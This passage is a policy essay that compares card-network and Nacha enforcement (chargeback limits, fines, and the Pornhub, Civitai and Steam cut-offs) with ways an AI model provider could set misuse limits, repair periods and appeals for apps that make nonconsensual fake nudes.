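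If the company also makes 20,000 bank debits over two months, more than 100 unauthorised returns would put it over Nacha's limit. According to *Nacha Fines Explained* (Cone, 2026), once Nacha asks about the rate, the company's bank has ten banking days to explain it and 30 days to bring it below 0.5%. The bank must then keep the rate there for another 180 days. If the bank doesn't do this, Nacha can fine it up to $100,000 a month, rising to $500,000 after three months without a solution, and may suspend the company.

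Nacha also has softer limits. Its *Risk and Quality Rules Fact Sheet* (2019) lists them as 15% of a merchant's debits returned for any reason and 3% returned for administrative reasons, such as a wrong account number. Exceeding either one prompts an inquiry but isn't a violation in itself.

An acquirer has reasons to drop a merchant long before the penalties reach their maximum. Visa also limits the combined ratio for all of an acquirer's merchants to 0.5%, with a second limit of 0.7% for more serious breaches. PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* (2026) states that when an acquirer exceeds these limits, each of its merchants at 0.5% or higher pays $4 or $8 a case. The photo-editing company could therefore be well under its own limit and still pay because of its acquirer's other customers.

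### Limits far below a majority

Using 1.5% as a threshold for withdrawal would imply, assuming no displacement and no substitutes, that a disputed payment does about 66 times as much harm as an ordinary payment does good. That seems too high for most disputes. The limits make more sense as a way to find merchants that do much worse than others, and a merchant that crosses one gets a warning or a fee before being removed. An AI provider could likewise use a low limit to decide which features need attention and a much higher one to decide which to withdraw.

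Mastercard also has a category for merchants whose business is mostly fraud. It can investigate a merchant with at least $50,000 of sales in 120 days if three of four conditions hold. Two of the conditions are that fraud makes up at least 70% of sales and that the merchant has been submitting payments for less than six months. Mastercard then names the merchant to other banks for a year.

From 1 April 2027, Mastercard will add a tier for merchants whose fraud reports and other chargebacks equal at least 50% of the previous month's sales. Penalties will start at $5,000 in the first month and reach $100,000 by the third, according to ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard GMAP Compliance for Merchant Portfolios*. Mastercard will also lower its ordinary 1.5% limit in stages, to 0.9% by 2031. ChargebackHelp sells services to merchants and is describing a bulletin sent to acquirers. Mastercard had not presented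 the programme publicly when Justt's *Mastercard GMAP* appeared, so merchants were learning the rules second-hand.

### What happened to merchants over the limit

PaymentsFirst (2026), a guide to Nacha's enforcement, describes real cases under invented names. One merchant, "Holmes Credit Services", offered cash advances for a monthly fee. Customers' banks returned 1,394 (1.17%) of its 119,200 debits as unauthorised. After the 30 days allowed for repairs, the rate was still 1.04%, so Nacha's enforcement panel fined the merchant's bank $5,000 a month. Three months later it doubled the fine. The merchant blocked people from opening several accounts and fixed a fault that had created debits under invalid names. After two months of the higher fine, the rate was 0.41% and the panel ended the penalty.

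In this case, a limit led to repairs instead of a ban, though the process took about half a year. The panel could wait because customers' banks had returned the disputed debits, but the harm from a fake nude can't be reversed that way.

Two other cases show how the ratio can mislead. "Power Sources" went over the limit after its registered customers began paying through a competitor. The remaining payments came mostly from guests, who dispute more often, so the rate rose even though the bank reported no new kind of abuse. A photo editor's misuse share would rise in the same way if the swimwear shop left. In the other case, a healthcare payment processor had a return rate of 1.31%. Its bank explained that business customers had authorised the debits, but their accounts automatically rejected them because the customers had not updated their filters. The panel still fined the bank for seven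 months.

### The missing complaint

The larger problem is that payment companies count disputed charges, and only the payer can dispute a charge. A man who pays $10 to undress a colleague in a photograph and gets the picture he wanted has no reason to ask for his money back. The colleague has no part in the transaction, so she can't dispute it. If 60% of requests to the photo editor were of this kind, its chargeback rate could still be close to zero.

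A filter might even raise the dispute rate, because customers who paid for fake nudes and got refusals would have a reason to dispute the charge. The company could then breach Visa's limit because it had reduced the abuse. Card networks built the ratio programmes to protect cardholders and banks, and the scores measure almost nothing about harm to anyone else.

### Decisions without a number

For that harm, the networks rely on judgement. Mastercard prohibits transactions that are illegal or that, in its opinion, may damage its brand. An investigation can start with a police referral, a complaint or Mastercard's own checks, and doesn't require a minimum share of sales to be involved. The acquirer has two business days to respond if a government body started the case, and usually five otherwise. The penalty can be $200,000 per merchant, or $2,500 a day if the acquirer can prove that the violation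 began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice.

Mastercard may waive the whole penalty if the acquirer finds and stops the violation before Mastercard finds it. If Mastercard finds it first, an acquirer that stops it within two business days can have the penalty reduced by 75% if it uses an approved monitoring service, or by 25% if it doesn't. This gives acquirers a much clearer financial reason to look for violations than the EU's nudification ban gives AI providers.

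Mastercard requires faster action in the cases that worry it most. The payment company Solidgate reports that since July 2026, Mastercard has given acquirers 72 hours to investigate certain signs that a merchant is a scam, and has required them to block the merchant's payments immediately if they confirm the scam.

In December 2020, a New York Times column described videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub. Within a week, Mastercard ended card payments on the site and Visa suspended them. Pornhub then removed every video from unverified uploaders, which was most of its library. Mastercard said it had confirmed unlawful content on the site, but it didn't say what share of the content was unlawful and wasn't applying any published limit on that share.

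Rules that followed in 2021 require sites that sell adult content and let users upload or generate it to keep written consent from everyone shown. The site must also check the uploader's identity, review material before publication and resolve complaints within seven business days. Anyone depicted can ask for removal, and the site must take the material down at once if it can't establish consent. If the site disputes a claim that consent was legally void, a neutral body decides at the site's expense.

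Unlike the chargeback limits, these rules protect the person in the picture. An undressing app that followed them would lose nearly all its business. But they apply to merchants that sell adult content, and the photo-editing company would call itself a software firm. Honest sites also have to pay to register. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* (2026) lists a fee of $1,000 a year for each merchant in the high-risk categories, plus two cents and 0.1% on each payment.

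**Civitai and Tensor.Art.** In 2025, Civitai lost its card processor despite its ban on models of real people and its tighter rules on sexual content. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments stopped on 23 May, after which users could no longer start memberships or buy the currency they spend on generating images. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, then announced "temporary" restrictions on pornography and on depictions of real celebrities, and blamed pressure from payment processors. The restrictions therefore covered pornography about invented characters as well as fake nudes of real people.

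In July 2025, two large online games shops, Steam and Itch.io, restricted adult games after an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, lobbied payment companies over games that depicted rape and incest. Valve, which runs Steam, removed many titles and banned content that breaks payment companies' rules. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including games nobody had complained about, while it reviewed them.

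Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required the restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly, and that processors had cited Mastercard's rule on brand damage. Both accounts could be accurate. If a network threatens acquirers with a large penalty for an undefined offence, the firms below it will restrict games that might qualify, even if the network never names one.

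### The attorneys general's letter

On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general of American states and territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about deepfake NCII (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked how the companies identify such tools and content and cut them off from payments. They also asked the companies to commit to doing more, including searching for such sellers instead of waiting for reports. The attorneys general noted that some sellers displayed the payment companies' logos on their pages.

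None of the six companies appears to have published a detailed reply. The request is easy to apply to an app that advertises undressing, but harder to apply to a general editor because the letter doesn't define how much abuse makes an editor a deepfake tool. A payment company also can't tell from its own data how often an editor is abused. It would need the provider's usage figures, and few providers would volunteer figures that could get their accounts closed.

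### Whether cutting off payments works

The best evidence comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced spam emails to the shops behind them and bought some of the goods. The sellers could replace web addresses and servers cheaply, but three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, software and counterfeit goods in the study.

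*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) examined what happened when brand owners made test purchases and reported the sellers' accounts to the card networks. Banks closed accounts, and many sellers had trouble finding new ones. The method worked because a merchant account takes time and paperwork to replace, but someone had to keep buying and reporting because sellers who found another bank could resume selling.

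A later study, *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016), examined websites that knock other sites offline for a fee. These are closer to nudification apps because they are cheap online services with nothing to ship. After the researchers reported the sites' PayPal accounts, PayPal closed accounts faster and some of the services shut down. Others moved to Bitcoin. At one service that accepted only Bitcoin, a far smaller share of registered users paid than at services that had taken PayPal, though the services differed in other ways too.

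A business can therefore survive on cryptocurrency, but it probably loses customers. Pornhub also turned to cryptocurrency for subscriptions after the card networks left. Someone who wants a fake nude on a whim is less likely to set up a digital wallet than to type in a card number. But cryptocurrency has become easier to use since 2016, so the effect may be smaller now. Sellers can also hide card payments by sending them through another company's account, which Mastercard calls transaction laundering.

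No comparable study has measured how a payment cut-off affects the number of fake nudes. A cut-off should hurt commercial apps most, since they need income to pay for servers and advertising, but it can't stop people who run free models at home.

### Payment companies as censors

In August 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to investigate Mastercard's consent rules. ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) argues roughly as follows:

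1. Adult sites can't survive without Mastercard, so its rules work like law for the whole industry.
2. The rules are vague about what they forbid, and extend to content that merely appears illegal.
3. Sites that fear losing payments therefore remove lawful material as well.
4. Performers lose income and can't avoid the loss by moving, because nearly every site takes Mastercard.

The later case of the games shops strongly supports the third premise, but the evidence about income is weaker. In a survey of 105 adult content creators, 90% reported at least one bad effect of the policy, such as a closed account or delayed payments. The survey shows that these harms are real, but it is too small to show how common they are.

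The ACLU is less persuasive when it argues that the rules add little because the authorities already deal with such abuse. Its main example is a federal law that requires producers to record performers' ages. Mastercard's rules concern whether a performer agreed to appear in the video and to its publication, which a record of her age doesn't show. A critic would make the strongest case by accepting the consent rules and objecting to the undefined parts, such as brand damage.

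Merchants also have few ways to contest a decision, and people depicted on adult sites have a better route to a neutral decision than they do. A business on Mastercard's shared list can ask the acquirer that listed it for removal, and the acquirer must answer within 30 days. But Mastercard generally removes an entry early only if the acquirer reports a mistake or the merchant has fixed a data-security failure. When a merchant is investigated for mostly fraudulent sales, the acquirer has 15 days to contest the finding, but the merchant cannot contest it itself.

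American policy has moved towards the critics' side. On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "debanking", which told bank regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a reason for concern about its customers. In the order, he also objected to financial firms refusing people over their political or religious beliefs, or over lawful business that the firm dislikes for political reasons. The attorneys general sent their letter 15 days later. The order and the letter don't conflict over an app that breaks the law, but a payment company dealing with a lawful adult site faces pressure from both sides. The order may not help that site much, because a processor can say its concern is fraud or network penalties rather than politics.

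### What an AI provider could copy

The closest parallel to a card network is a model developer whose business customers build apps on its model, because it also sees many businesses at once and can cut any of them off. The developer could publish a limit on the share of use that is misuse, a lower level at which it would start asking questions, and the steps that follow a breach. An app maker that exceeded the limit would get a written notice, ten days to explain and 30 days to fix the problem, and the developer would keep checking for six months.

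Some details would need to change. A limit of 0.5% on flagged requests would catch nearly everyone, because a classifier with a specificity of 0.99 wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. The developer should apply the limit to a corrected estimate or to a sample that people have checked. Minimum counts like Visa's 1,500 cases stop a tiny merchant from breaching a limit after two disputes, but they are wrong for severe harm, because a developer that copied Visa's figure would ignore 1,499 fake nudes a month.

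Abuse should not continue while a developer repairs its app. If an app receives 6,000 abusive requests a month, the six months that Holmes Credit Services took would allow about 36,000 more. During the repair period, the developer could block edits that expose more of a person's body and leave the rest of the app running. That would let the swimwear shop's supplier fix its product without losing its whole business.

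The developer would also need to give people in the pictures a way to complain, since the app's customers won't do it for them. Mastercard's adult-content rules offer a model, but they allow seven business days to resolve a complaint, which is a long time to leave a fake nude online.

AI developers should avoid undefined offences. An app maker that loses access because it "damaged the brand" can't tell what to fix, and other app makers will respond by blocking anything that looks risky. The developer should name the rule, give the measured share of misuse and let someone outside the team that made the decision hear an appeal. A wrongly removed app maker can switch to another model, which is much easier than finding an alternative to Visa. It could no longer do so if the main developers shared a list of banned customers and kept each name on it for five years.
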